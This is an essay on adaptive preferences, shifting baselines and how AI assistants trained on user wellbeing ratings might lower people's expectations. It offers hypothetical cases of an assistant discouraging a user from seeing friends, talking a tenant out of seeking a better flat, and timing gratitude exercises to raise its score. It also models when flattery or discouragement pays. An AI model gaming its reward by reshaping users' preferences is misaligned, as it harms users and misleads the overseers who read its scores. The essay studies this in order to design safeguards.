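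When two lives are compared on several capabilities, one is better if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. If the user has lost touch with her friends but gained a healthier routine, this rule can't rank her life before and after the change until somebody decides how much each difference matters. Nussbaum went further than Sen and listed ten central capabilities, each with a threshold that a just society must bring everyone up to. One is affiliation, which includes being able to live with others and care about them. The list is appealing because a person below a threshold is still owed help after she stops complaining. Nussbaum treats the list as a proposal for debate.

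The list protects people's ability to do something and leaves them free not to do it. Someone who fasts, for example, isn't deprived in the way a starving person is. This makes the approach less bossy than it first sounds, but according to the Pomona notes, it also means that people with distorted preferences will choose by those preferences. If the user's friends would still be glad to see her, she still has the capability and just isn't using it. An assistant that talked her out of wanting to go would therefore pass the test, at least for a while. But after she has turned them down for two years, her friends stop inviting her, and she loses the capability too. An auditor would do better to check whether anyone still invites her than to count how often she has dinner with friends.

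### Who may overrule a contented person?

Telling people that they don't know what is good for them has an ugly history, and several philosophers think that talk of adaptive preferences continues it. Serene Khader thinks some of these preferences do call for intervention. But according to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks this is compatible with recognizing that oppressed people run their own lives and often choose reasonably among bad options. On her account, such a preference is bad because it doesn't lead to a flourishing life.

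The user may be an example of this. Suppose she works nights and her friends are free only in the evenings. Talking to an assistant at three in the morning is then sensible. A different shift would help her, but telling her that she has forgotten how to value friendship would only insult her.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends the standard that Elster attacked. It argues that poor women who put up with bad conditions often already prefer better ones and would choose them if they knew they could, so they need information about their options rather than different preferences. An assistant could run a simple test of this by telling the user that two of her friends are having dinner on Thursday and would like her to come. If she goes, and then goes again, her contentment with monthly visits did not reflect a strong preference for them. If she declines several such invitations,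 the auditor has a better reason to believe that she is content.

Khader and Nussbaum both rely on some view of what a good life contains. Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum, by relying on such a view, shows people one kind of respect but withholds another that they are also owed. Asking everyone to agree on a list of what a good life contains would help, but someone then has to decide whose opinions count. If the people drawing up the list exclude anyone whose preferences look adapted, they will end up with the same list they started with.

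Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, defends many adaptive preferences. When people give up an unreachable career and come to love an available one, he argues, their new preference gives them as good a reason to act as any other. He thinks a preference is worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection, and he uses this test to separate such preferences from the fox's. He also notes that the fox, as people usually tell the story, is mistaken about the grapes, whereas a fox who no longer cared for sharp fruit would not be. This distinction is useful to an auditor, who can check a claim such as "Your friends are too busy to see you" but not a new liking for quiet.

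Bruckner's critics reply that a person who aims very low to avoid frustration may endorse the result and still waste her talents. He accepts that this is a real disagreement, but he disagrees with them.

The dispute is sharpest over disability. Many disabled people rate their lives highly, and other people often explain this away as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this explanation is circular, because it treats disabled people's contentment as adaptation only by first assuming that disability makes them worse off. A hostile majority could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man's contentment. Barnes accepts that a disability can make particular things harder and that becoming disabled can be painful, but she denies that being disabled must make a life worse overall, apart from the effects of how other people treat disabled people.

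The German and British panels described earlier, in which people who became disabled were still much less satisfied years later, don't refute this. They followed people who lost abilities they had built their lives around, which someone born deaf has not gone through. They also can't separate the effect of an impairment from that of a lost job or a building with no ramp. And they don't support lowering the score of a disabled user who answers 8, since the panels' disabled members reported dissatisfaction when they felt it. A designer who lowered her score because he would hate to use a wheelchair would be replacing what she knows about her own life with his guess.

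By the same argument, an auditor shouldn't dismiss the contentment of the user who sees less of her friends just because the auditor thinks everyone needs a weekly dinner. She has also lived both ways, which is a reason to believe her. But the assistant helped form her view, and it scored better once she held it. Nothing comparable is true of a contented wheelchair user, so an auditor can doubt her answer without doubting the wheelchair user's.

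### Can fading happiness be appropriate?

All these arguments concern contentment with bad conditions. Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, asks more basically whether anyone whose feelings adapt, to good things or bad, gets something wrong. The title comes from a children's story in which an old lady thinks her house is too small. A wise old man has her take in a hen, a goat, a pig and a cow, then put them all out again, and the same house now seems enormous to her. It seems she must have misjudged its size at least once.

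Gregory assumes that happiness, like fear or anger, can be a fitting or unfitting response to something. Fear is a more fitting response to a spreading cancer than to a house spider. Similarly, it seems fitting to be happy to the extent that one's circumstances are good. This is separate from whether the happiness is useful, just as it may be wise to laugh at the boss's joke even if it isn't funny.

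The trouble is that there is a limit to how happy a human being can be, whereas circumstances can always be better. If happiness had to be proportional to goodness on an unlimited scale, no achievable life would merit even 1% of a person's capacity for joy. A man who lost his home and family and then got them back ought, on that view, to feel nothing. Gregory rejects this and lets happiness rise steeply at first and then level off. He draws the curves without an equation, but one that matches the values he mentions is:

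H = 100·(1 − e^(−k·g))

Here g is how good the circumstances are, H is the fitting level of happiness from 0 to 100, and k sets how quickly the curve flattens. If k is 0.4, clean drinking water, which Gregory supposes is worth 4 units, merits a happiness of 80. Someone whose life has improved to 10 units should have a happiness of 98, and improving further to 12 units would merit only one more point.

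No fixed curve for how happy people should be suits everyone. If the curve levels off only in paradise, nobody alive should be more than faintly happy, but if it levels off at the life of a fourteenth-century labourer, most people today should be close to ecstatic and almost indifferent to anything that happens to them. Gregory concludes that the curve has to move with a person's circumstances. With k at 0.2, the same clean water merits 55, and going from 10 to 12 is worth more than four points. A couple whose joy at their wedding never faded would have little room left to be glad about anything else. Similarly, a man with arthritis should be sad about it for a time, and then less so, because he may need to respond to something worse.

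This argument shows only that the labourer and the modern professional need different curves. Each could still keep one curve for life, set to the range that a life like theirs is likely to cover. Good news could then make them happier without the feeling fading as quickly as it usually does. Gregory replies, in effect, that after a great early success, later good news could add little, but that is true only if the curve flattens too soon.

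A more damaging objection is that another party can manipulate any of the things Gregory suggests might move the curve. He leaves the matter open, but suggests that happiness might respond only to new goods, to being better off than in nearby possible situations, or to getting more than was recently probable. If the assistant makes it unlikely that the user's friends will call, a monthly visit becomes a fitting cause for delight under the last suggestion. Sen's exploited worker could be fittingly content for the same reason. Gregory could answer that only changes nobody has engineered should move the curve, but he would then need the no-AI counterfactual, with all its difficulties.

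Even if Gregory is right, an auditor can't count adapted satisfaction as success. In his argument, the amount of happiness that fits someone's circumstances can change while the circumstances stay equally good. The stronger that argument is, the less an auditor can learn from a rating of 7 about how well someone is living. The user may be right to feel fine about monthly visits even if weekly visits would be better for her.

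### Help and exploitation

People often ask for help with their expectations, and a rule forbidding it would do harm. Suppose a man never invites anyone to dinner because he thinks that anything short of a perfect evening would humiliate him. If a therapist persuades him that pasta is good enough, he lowers his standards and sees more of his friends. A therapist can't bring back a widow's husband, so she gives up no chance of undoing the loss by accepting it. Elster opens his chapter with the prayer of Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for the serenity to accept what one can't change, the courage to change what one can, and the wisdom to tell them apart. Telling them apart is most of the difficulty. The man who lost most of his hearing at fifty, for example, couldn't get it back, but he could turn on captions.

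Gratitude exercises are harder to judge. A user who writes down three good things every Saturday night may notice pleasures she had been overlooking, and everything she writes may be true. If the assistant schedules the exercise for ten minutes before the Sunday question, the exercise may raise her rating without changing her week. If her employer is cheating her of overtime pay, a list of reasons to be thankful for the job may delay a complaint she ought to make.

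The tenant's assistant told her in one sentence that hardly anyone her age owns a home. Finding her a better flat would have taken hours of searching and dozens of messages to landlords. But a kind therapist might have used the same words, so an auditor can't identify exploitation from the sentence alone. The table shows tests of five criteria that might work better.

| Criterion | Exploitation it would allow | Help it would forbid |
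|---|---|---|
| The user gave informed consent | A lonely user knowingly signs up for "positive thinking" after the assistant has crowded out her friends | A friend comforts a grieving man without asking permission first |
| She can reverse the change | The tenant's hopes can recover next month, but the good flat has gone | Therapy rids someone of a craving for gambling permanently |
| No better conditions were available | The assistant knows of no better flat because it never looked | A nurse who could win promotion gets help to stop wanting it, so that she can be at home more |
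| The adviser gains nothing | A free service run by a charity persuades wives to expect less of their husbands | A therapist charges for her time |
| The user endorses it on reflection | The assistant has persuaded her so thoroughly that she approves of that too | A recently bereaved father hears that the pain will ease, and angrily rejects the idea |

Reflection is the most attractive of these because it leaves the decision with the person, but it needs a definition. It has to require more than a little thought, or people could endorse almost anything, but it can't require knowing everything relevant, because nobody does. A workable compromise is to ask the user whether she still approves after a few weeks away from the assistant, when she has a real invitation to consider. Her answer would at least show whether her approval lasts without the assistant there to reinforce it.

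Asking who gains from a person's lowered hopes helps assign the burden of proof, but it is a poor way to decide whether the person has lost something, because companies and therapists are both entitled to earn money by helping. When a lowered hope saves the system work or raises its score, the company should have to show that it first tried to improve the person's conditions. In the tenant's case, it should have to show a record of the search for other flats and an honest account of the results, both made before the assistant said anything about what people her age can expect. If the search turned up two flats and she preferred to stay near her mother, the assistant can help her enjoy the flat she has.

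This rule gives a clear answer about the user with fewer friends only if someone kept the conversations. If the assistant told her about every invitation and she turned them down, the auditor should accept her 7 and leave her alone. If it replied "you've earned a quiet night" whenever she hesitated, she has lost something, whatever she now says about it. The rule is too demanding in some cases, since a man whose wife died this morning doesn't need a report on the available options. It is too lenient when the company itself caused the user's lack of good options, so the auditor also has to ask why there are so few.

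### Raising the set point

A more radical proposal is to raise people's set point, the level of happiness to which they tend to return after good and bad events, without changing their conditions or expectations. Set points differ between people, and some people seem to have a high one by luck. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that humanity should use drugs and genetic engineering to raise everyone's, so that even a bad day would feel better than a good one does now.

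In the earlier model of one user, raising her set point adds a constant to her satisfaction that adaptation never removes. One extra point a week adds up to 45 points over 45 weeks, while a lasting two-point improvement in her conditions adds 10 if she adapts fully. A system that could raise set points, or recommend a product that did, would therefore have little reason to do anything else for its users.

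A raised set point need not make people stop trying. If it adds the same amount to every outcome, their order stays the same, so a person who knew her options well would still choose the better flat. Pearce emphasises this, and wants people to keep their ups and downs at a higher level. Contentment is more likely to reduce effort in someone who is still finding out what is possible, like the simulated agents whose low aspirations kept them from looking for food. A raised set point would also push many users towards the top of a ten-point scale, where the company could no longer tell a good year from a very good one.

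Sen's objection fully applies if the overworked man takes a drug that makes him cheerful, because he is still overworked and his employer has one fewer complaint to deal with. On Gregory's account, his cheerfulness may also not fit his circumstances. A prisoner who feels wonderful while facing torture has failed to respond to his situation, even though we might want him to have that relief.

Yet doctors raise people's mood every day, and few object. A woman with long-standing depression may be unable to enjoy seeing her friends, and treatment can restore that ability. Her case differs from the cheerful worker's in what the treatment lets her do, which an auditor can observe. She can also stop taking the pills. If parents choose a child's mood through a genetic change before birth, the child has no such choice and no memory of an earlier mood for comparison.

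## Keeping a baseline across generations

A user who sees her friends less often than she used to can remember seeing them more. Her children may grow up thinking that seeing friends once a month is normal, and sincerely tell an auditor that they have lost nothing by using the assistant.

### Fisheries scientists and Houston schoolchildren

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem in his own profession in 1995, in the essay that named shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later declines from there. By the time their successors started, there were fewer fish, and the smaller stock became the new normal. Each generation could measure the decline correctly and still aim to restore stocks to a level that its predecessors would have found alarming. Pauly later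 applied the idea, in The Solutions Journal, to how each generation judges "the world and society around it".

In *Environmental Amnesia*, the psychologist Peter Kahn describes a 1995 study of 72 Black children in inner-city Houston. Two-thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, and they could often explain it well. Only a third thought Houston had any, although it was one of the most polluted cities in the United States and often smelled of oil refineries. Kahn thinks this was because the children had seen little else to compare it with. But perhaps nobody had told them the smell was pollution. Interviews with children who had moved there from somewhere cleaner would have tested his explanation more directly.

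Kahn calls the effect environmental generational amnesia, and thinks it is harder to correct than the problem Pauly described. Pauly believed that scientists could correct their baselines by consulting old records. Kahn argues that people form their sense of normal nature in early childhood, so records are less likely to change it (*Reflections on*, 2026). If the same is true of social life, a thirty-year-old who learns how often people met their friends before the assistant existed might be surprised, but not feel that she is missing anything.

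### Three generations of fishers

In Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply for sixty years, researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common there. Old fishers have had more days in which to make a large catch, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 25.

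A difference between old and young doesn't prove that standards have shifted, because old people may remember a decline that never happened. Under a scheme that Papworth and colleagues worked out in 2009, a researcher also needs data on how the environment really changed. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) builds on that scheme. If the data confirm a decline that older people know about and younger people don't, that suggests generational amnesia. If people who lived through the decline believe that things were always like this, they have personal amnesia. A company needs to know which it is dealing with, because it can make up for generational amnesia by interviewing its oldest users, but if those users have forgotten too, only records made at the time will help.

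In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) asked 330 people how the numbers of ten British bird species had changed, and compared the answers with long-term bird counts. Older people's answers matched the counts better. Older people were also more likely to think that three of the declining species needed more protection, so young people's ignorance of past numbers could weaken support for conservation.

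*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, which contained 77 measures of how people of different ages saw environmental conditions. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of these measures and younger people in 9, while 13 were unclear. But this count gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. Some of the studies asked only whether the environment had changed, and older people have had longer to see it change. Researchers who found no difference may not have published their results. Every study compared age groups at one point in time, so none shows a population's standards falling over time.

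The effect doesn't always appear. In England, researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds or set targets for protecting them. For six species, more and less experienced people gave similar estimates of present numbers, the highest past numbers and what the target should be. The researchers calculated that any difference a larger sample might have revealed would have been too small to matter much in practice. The interviewees may have done better than the fishers because monitoring birds involves keeping records. If so, an auditor who works with good records may avoid the problem even when users don't.

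### Losing a quarter without noticing

Suppose that when the assistant launches, adults spend 100 evenings a year with friends. Each generation loses a tenth of the evenings it started with and accepts the loss. The launch generation goes from 100 evenings to 90, their children from 90 to 81, and their grandchildren from 81 to 72.9. Over three generations, people lose 27.1% of their evenings together, though no generation sees a drop of more than 10%. After n generations, 100 × 0.9ⁿ evenings are left, so fewer than 50 remain after seven generations.

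The Sunday ratings wouldn't show this. Suppose users answer 7 when life is as it was in their youth and subtract a tenth of a point for each percent they have lost since. Every generation then starts at 7 and ends at 6. Because users were born in different years, the average stays near 6.5 for as long as the decline continues. If a generation lasts thirty years, the launch generation loses about one evening every three years, which few people would notice.

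An auditor could still work out the whole loss by multiplying what each generation reported (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The same kind of chaining produced the corrected American happiness series, and errors build up in the same way. If each generation thought it had lost 8% rather than 10%, the product would be 0.779, and the auditor would miss nearly a fifth of the loss. The calculation also works only if someone kept the grandparents' answers.

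### When standards rise

Gains can disappear from the ratings in the same way. If health improves by 10% each generation, it goes from 100 to 133.1 in three generations, but nobody reports a gain of more than 10%. Similarly, a woman whose grandmother needed her husband's permission to open a bank account is unlikely to rate her own life higher because she has the right to open one herself. She may be angry that she earns less than the man at the next desk, and rate her life at 7, just as her grandmother did.

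The age at which people consider someone old has risen in this way. *Postponing Old Age* (Wettstein, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 14,056 Germans who were asked at what age they would call someone old. According to the University of Michigan (2024), people said that old age began a year later for every four or five years that passed. People born between 1911 and 1935 also thought it began earlier than people born afterwards did. A 68-year-old man might therefore complain to his doctor about a stiff knee that a man of the previous generation might have blamed on his age.

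Heidelberg University's *Feelings about Ageing amidst Increased Quality of Life and Societal Perceptions* (2021) reports that older Germans and Americans felt no better about their own ageing than people of the same age had about twenty years earlier, even though older people's quality of life had improved over several decades. Rising standards may help explain this result too, but the researchers suggest other reasons, including society's negative view of ageing and growing fears of losing control.

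Ratings are better at detecting fast changes than slow ones, in either direction. If women lost the right to a bank account overnight, their ratings would probably drop at once, but if they lost it through small restrictions spread over ninety years, each generation might object only to the restrictions introduced in its own time. An assistant scored on ratings would get little credit for a slow improvement in health and little blame for a slow decline in friendship.

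### Raising children with the assistant

*Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. The values of a company's users change in this way, and so do those of the raters it pays to score the assistant's replies.

Suppose the assistant tells a man who has been at home all week that he might like to ring a friend. The first generation of raters thinks this is considerate, but later raters who grew up with fewer evenings out find it pushy and score it lower. After the next round of training, the assistant suggests it less often. Users then see their friends even less, and the next generation of raters finds the suggestion even odder.

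Rising standards can also cause problems. Raters who have never seen anyone with measles may rate vaccination reminders as nagging. Training on those ratings could then remove reminders that helped keep the disease rare.

Meanwhile, the people who could describe life without the assistant die. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, warns that within two decades no leaders will remember growing up without digital tools. Her estimate is too early, since someone born in 1990 will be only 56 in 2046. People who were twenty when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will be eighty in 2082. A company therefore has decades to interview them, but it would do better to start now, while their memories of life without the assistant are recent.

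### Why retraining doesn't prevent lock-in

Retraining the assistant every year on people's new answers may not prevent lock-in, in which a whole society's standards stop changing and become harder to revise, because the previous version has already influenced those answers. If engineers treat the answers as independent evidence of what people think, they count the assistant's influence as a reason to continue that influence.

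Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this into a mathematical model. A group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how many evenings with friends a year keep most people from getting lonely. Everyone keeps making their own imprecise observations. The AI combines what people believe and tells them the result, and they combine it with what they have seen for themselves. Their confidence follows this rule:

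q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W·q(t)

Here p is the confidence that each participant's own observations justify, q is their confidence overall, and W is a table of how much each participant trusts each of the others. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2. With N participants, including the AI, the result depends on whether

(N − 1)·λ1·λ2 > 1

The AI learns a person's belief, passes it on to everybody as its own opinion, and then learns it again as what everybody thinks. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)·λ1·λ2. If this factor is 1.1, then after fifty round trips the earliest observations count more than a hundred times as much as a new one. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if the factor is above 1, and finds the right one if it is 1 or below. With a hundred people,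 lock-in occurs whenever the weights λ1 and λ2 are both above about 0.1, although they note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

In this model, the weight λ1 measures how strongly the AI learns from its users, so giving their answers more weight in retraining makes lock-in more likely. An AI that did not learn from them would break the feedback loop, but it would keep the standards it had in its launch year.

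The model assumes that there is a right answer, but the question of how much friendship is enough may not have one. The model also has no births or deaths. New people could end the lock-in by bringing fresh observations, or they could strengthen it by learning the AI's answer before they have any experience of their own.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary, and the agents revised their views. On every topic, the opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

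To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used 837,989 conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models for a year. They measured how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. The data also show what people wrote about, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe or how they would rate their lives.

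There is reasonably good evidence that younger people often know less about how a declining environment used to be. Evidence on whether new versions of a chatbot make users' ideas more alike is early and mixed. No one has shown that people who grow up with an AI assistant accept less friendship, or less of anything else, as normal, and no one could have yet, because the oldest children born since ChatGPT's release are four. The three-generation decline in evenings with friends is extrapolated from research on what people know about fish and birds.

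### Four possible anchors

To detect such a decline, a company needs a baseline that doesn't change with its users. The table compares four candidates, using the two examples above and a minimum of 50.

| Anchor | Evenings fall from 100 to 72.9 | Health rises from 100 to 133.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed historical baseline | A loss of 27.1% | A gain of 33.1% |
| Minimum threshold of 50 | Nothing wrong until the seventh generation | No gain, because everyone was already above 50 |
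| Archived judgments of the launch generation | Worse than people at launch would have accepted | Better than people at launch expected |
| Each generation's own standard | A loss of at most 10% | A gain of at most 10% |

A fixed baseline gives the clearest answer, but someone has to choose the year. Gao and colleagues studied a district of Harbin, in northern China, beside a river that had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The river therefore has 15 fewer species than in the 1970s but nearly twice as many as in 2000. An assistant's launch year is a convenient baseline because the company can collect data then, but people at launch had already grown up with televisions and phones. Returning to a baseline may also be impossible. Soga and Gaston note that people have changed some ecosystems too much to restore them, and the same may be true of a town whose cafés have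 closed.

Thresholds work best where the human body sets them. A child needs about as much vitamin C as her great-grandmother did at the same age, whatever either of them is used to. Nobody can derive a minimum number of evenings with friends from biology, so each generation will be tempted to revise that number towards what people already do.

Archived judgments record how much people minded their conditions, which measurements leave out. The company could keep its first users' ratings of Maria, the fictional woman who sees a friend once a month, together with their reasons, and show them to those users' grandchildren. But old judgments also have shifting baselines. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared written records of wet and dry years in northern China between 1470 and 1900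 with evidence from tree rings. The two agreed better when the researchers judged each year against a period of 20 to 40 years, about one generation, than against all four centuries. The improvement was modest, at most about 20% on a weak correlation, but it suggests that chroniclers judged a drought's severity by the standards of their own lifetimes. A company should therefore store a description of the conditions with every judgment, such as how often a person rated "lonely" saw anyone, so that readers in ninety years can tell what the rating meant.

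Each generation's own standard is a poor way to detect slow change, but it can reveal concerns that people at launch hadn't thought of. If their grandchildren come to care about something that no launch survey mentioned, such as time when no machine is listening, only the grandchildren's own answers will show it.

### Does the past deserve any authority?

Many people would object to giving any weight to dead people's standards. An archive from 1950 would include plenty of respondents who thought a wife shouldn't have her own bank account, and by their standards her independence would count as a loss. Changed standards can be moral progress, and societies sometimes change them on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* cites moral education and campaigns against smoking, which most people now consider legitimate.

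This is a good argument against letting an old standard overrule a living person, but a weaker one against keeping a record of the standard, because people can learn from a record without obeying it. By the same argument, the present generation has no right to bind the next, which a company risks doing when it trains its assistant on today's raters.

How people react when they learn what came before often shows whether a change was progress or forgetting. A woman who hears about the old rule on her grandmother's bank account doesn't want it back, but a young fisher who hears about the grouper probably does want the fish back. An auditor could tell users honestly how people lived when the system launched, including what was bad about it, and ask which parts they would choose. If they reject the old way of life knowing what it was, their standard has a better claim to be progress than if they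 had never heard of it.

Kahn would expect this test to miss some losses, because people who have never known something may not want it even after reading about it. Letting people try it would be better, but a company can't give one user a town where all her friends are free a hundred evenings a year. It could instead look for places where people still meet that often, and ask those who moved there from elsewhere whether they would want to go back.

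## Setting the training objective and its safeguards

A company has to train the next version of its assistant before it can know how the current one will affect its users' grandchildren. It has to decide what to measure, when to ask users, how far into the future to count effects in the score, how much the assistant may change people, and which measurements to keep out of training.

### What to measure

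Engagement, or how much people use a product, is the easiest measure to collect, and it covers even users who never answer surveys. But people often do things they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which decides whether to continue when it doesn't. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's welfare.

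Suppose a woman wants to watch ten videos on average. Each is worth 1.5 to her, and whatever else she would do in that time is worth 1, so she gains 5. If each video has a probability p of hooking her impulsive self, she watches p/(1 − p) more on average after she has had enough. These are worth nothing to her, so she loses 1 on each. When p is 0.5, she watches 11 videos and gains 4. When p is 0.8, she watches 14 and gains 1. When p is 0.9, she would watch 19 and lose 4, so she stays away if she can see this coming. As p rises, the company would see sessions get longer until people suddenly quit, even if it had only wanted to make them happy. Sessions can also get longer because the videos got better, and length alone doesn't show which has happened.

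Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to separate the two in the data. They give each item an enrichment value, which is what the user gets out of it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. They assume that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate something than when they choose it, so comparing ratings with choices helps to estimate both. They then recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment:

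P·u(item) + (1 − P)·u(alternative)

P is the probability that the user chooses the item, u is enrichment, and the alternative is whatever she would do otherwise. Suppose a lecture is worth 10 but she would choose it only 10% of the time, while a popular science video is worth 6 and she would choose it 60% of the time. If she would otherwise be gambling, which is worth 2, the lecture scores 2.8 and the video 4.4. If she would otherwise be studying for an exam, which is worth 8, the lecture scores 8.2 and the video 6.8. In the second case, the system should recommend the lecture, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go back to studying.

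In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this rule gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. It also did best in a test based on real film ratings. But Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks for that test, and they treated their own model's estimates as the truth about the users, which favours their rule. They also assume that an item's value to a person stays fixed, so the method would need new ratings as people adapted. The method suits an assistant's suggestions better than its replies, because users can ignore suggestions but read replies as soon as they appear.

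### What OpenAI says about long-term benefit

Return visits are a compromise between clicks and surveys. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that people keep returning more to feeds ranked by predicted engagement than to chronological ones. A product that hooks people can therefore do well on return visits too.

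OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term". In its announcement, the company didn't say what the measure is or name any period longer than a month. It also didn't say whom it would compare its users with, or how it would notice that they had come to expect less.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to avoid "steering users with an agenda". In 2026, OpenAI also described a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue. A company could keep both of these commitments about its motives and still be unsure whether it had benefited a tenant who is now content with a worse flat.

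OpenAI treats emotional reliance on AI as a safety concern, alongside psychosis, mania and self-harm. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* gives the company's estimate that, in a given week, 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment in their conversations. That would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Counting such conversations can help the company find people in trouble, but it wouldn't reveal a small loss spread across all users, such as one fewer evening with friends each month. Studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked at wellbeing more directly and found that the effects of emotional use depend on both the model's behaviour and the user's.

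### When to ask

If a user rates a reply immediately, engineers know which reply she means, but she can't yet know how the advice will turn out. A tenant may be glad to hear that her flat is a good one, then later find out that a neighbour has moved somewhere better for the same rent. Asking a month later gives bad advice time to fail, but it also gives the assistant a month to change the standard by which she judges it. The company could ask about the same advice both times. Flattery should rate better on the day, while advice with slower benefits, such as taking a lip-reading class, may rate better after a month.

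The assistant shouldn't choose when users are asked about their wellbeing, or know in advance when the question is coming. If it always comes on Sunday, training can reinforce the assistant for making Saturdays pleasant. A separate service could send the question on a random day instead. Each person's answers would be noisier, because mood varies with the day of the week, but these differences average out across many users.

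Asking users frequently also has a drawback. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose among, rate or price the same options, and concludes that asking about preferences helps to form them. A user who has to grade her life every week may start to look for faults in it.

### How far ahead to optimize

Suppose the assistant can flatter a user about her work. This makes her one point happier this week, but half a point less happy in each of the next three, because her colleagues are less impressed. The assistant can also discourage her from looking for a better job. This makes her half a point less happy in the first week, when she is disappointed, and half a point happier in every later week, because she has stopped hoping. The table shows how much each action would add to the assistant's score.

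| Optimization horizon | Flattery | Discouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +1 | −0.5 |
| 2 weeks | +0.5 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 weeks | −0.5 | +1 |
| 26 weeks | −0.5 | +12 |

Flattery pays if the score covers one or two weeks, and discouragement pays from three weeks on. No horizon makes both unprofitable.

Carroll and colleagues explain that lengthening the horizon can have three effects. It lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, since training can't reinforce a ten-step plan if it only counts results up to five steps ahead. It gives influence that lowers the score at first more time to make up the loss. It also counts later harm in the score, which can make influence less attractive.

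They prove a theorem about the second effect for a simple case with two reward functions, where nothing happens by chance and a person who changes from the first reward function to the second can't change back. Suppose the system can get a higher long-run average rating from the changed person than it could ever get by leaving her as she was. If it maximizes the ratings she gives at each moment, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her, however much her ratings fall at first. In the example above, discouragement could lower her ratings by 100 points in the first week, and later gains would still make up for the loss in just under four years. The theorem doesn't say that the change is bad, since learning to read might also raise someone's ratings permanently.

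A system that looks only one step ahead will always show clickbait, because a headline that promises more than the article delivers gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust only later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a remedy. But a system with a longer horizon may also learn to form addictive habits in users, which take longer to produce a reward. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current recommenders do this.

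Testing a short and a long horizon doesn't show that the ones in between are safe. In another of their examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested only 5 and 16 would find no incentive to influence the person, and might then choose a horizon of 10, which has one.

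A fixed end date also causes a problem because harm after that date doesn't count. In the clickbait example, the best policy for a fixed period is to show ordinary news until the last step and then clickbait. The company can avoid this by moving the end date forward each day so that the horizon stays the same length. The horizon should be long enough to include the slowest benefit the company wants, such as a course that takes three months, but a long horizon requires other safeguards against slow influence.

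### Leaving room for chance

Some benefits take longer to appear than any horizon a company is likely to use. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, gives the example of hip-hop, which many listeners took years to appreciate. A recommender that tried hip-hop on disco fans for a few weeks in 1978 would have dropped it. In Knight's 2026 model, people enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar, and then tire of it. A recommender that treats high engagement as quality repeats people's favourites until they are sick of them. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because its own recommendations cause the boredom it predicts.

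In *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, Dolan (2026) reports that this recommender eventually stops trying anything new. In simulations with 1,000 trials, moderate errors in its predictions raised long-run satisfaction, because users came across unfamiliar styles and took breaks from their favourites. Too much randomness lowered satisfaction again.

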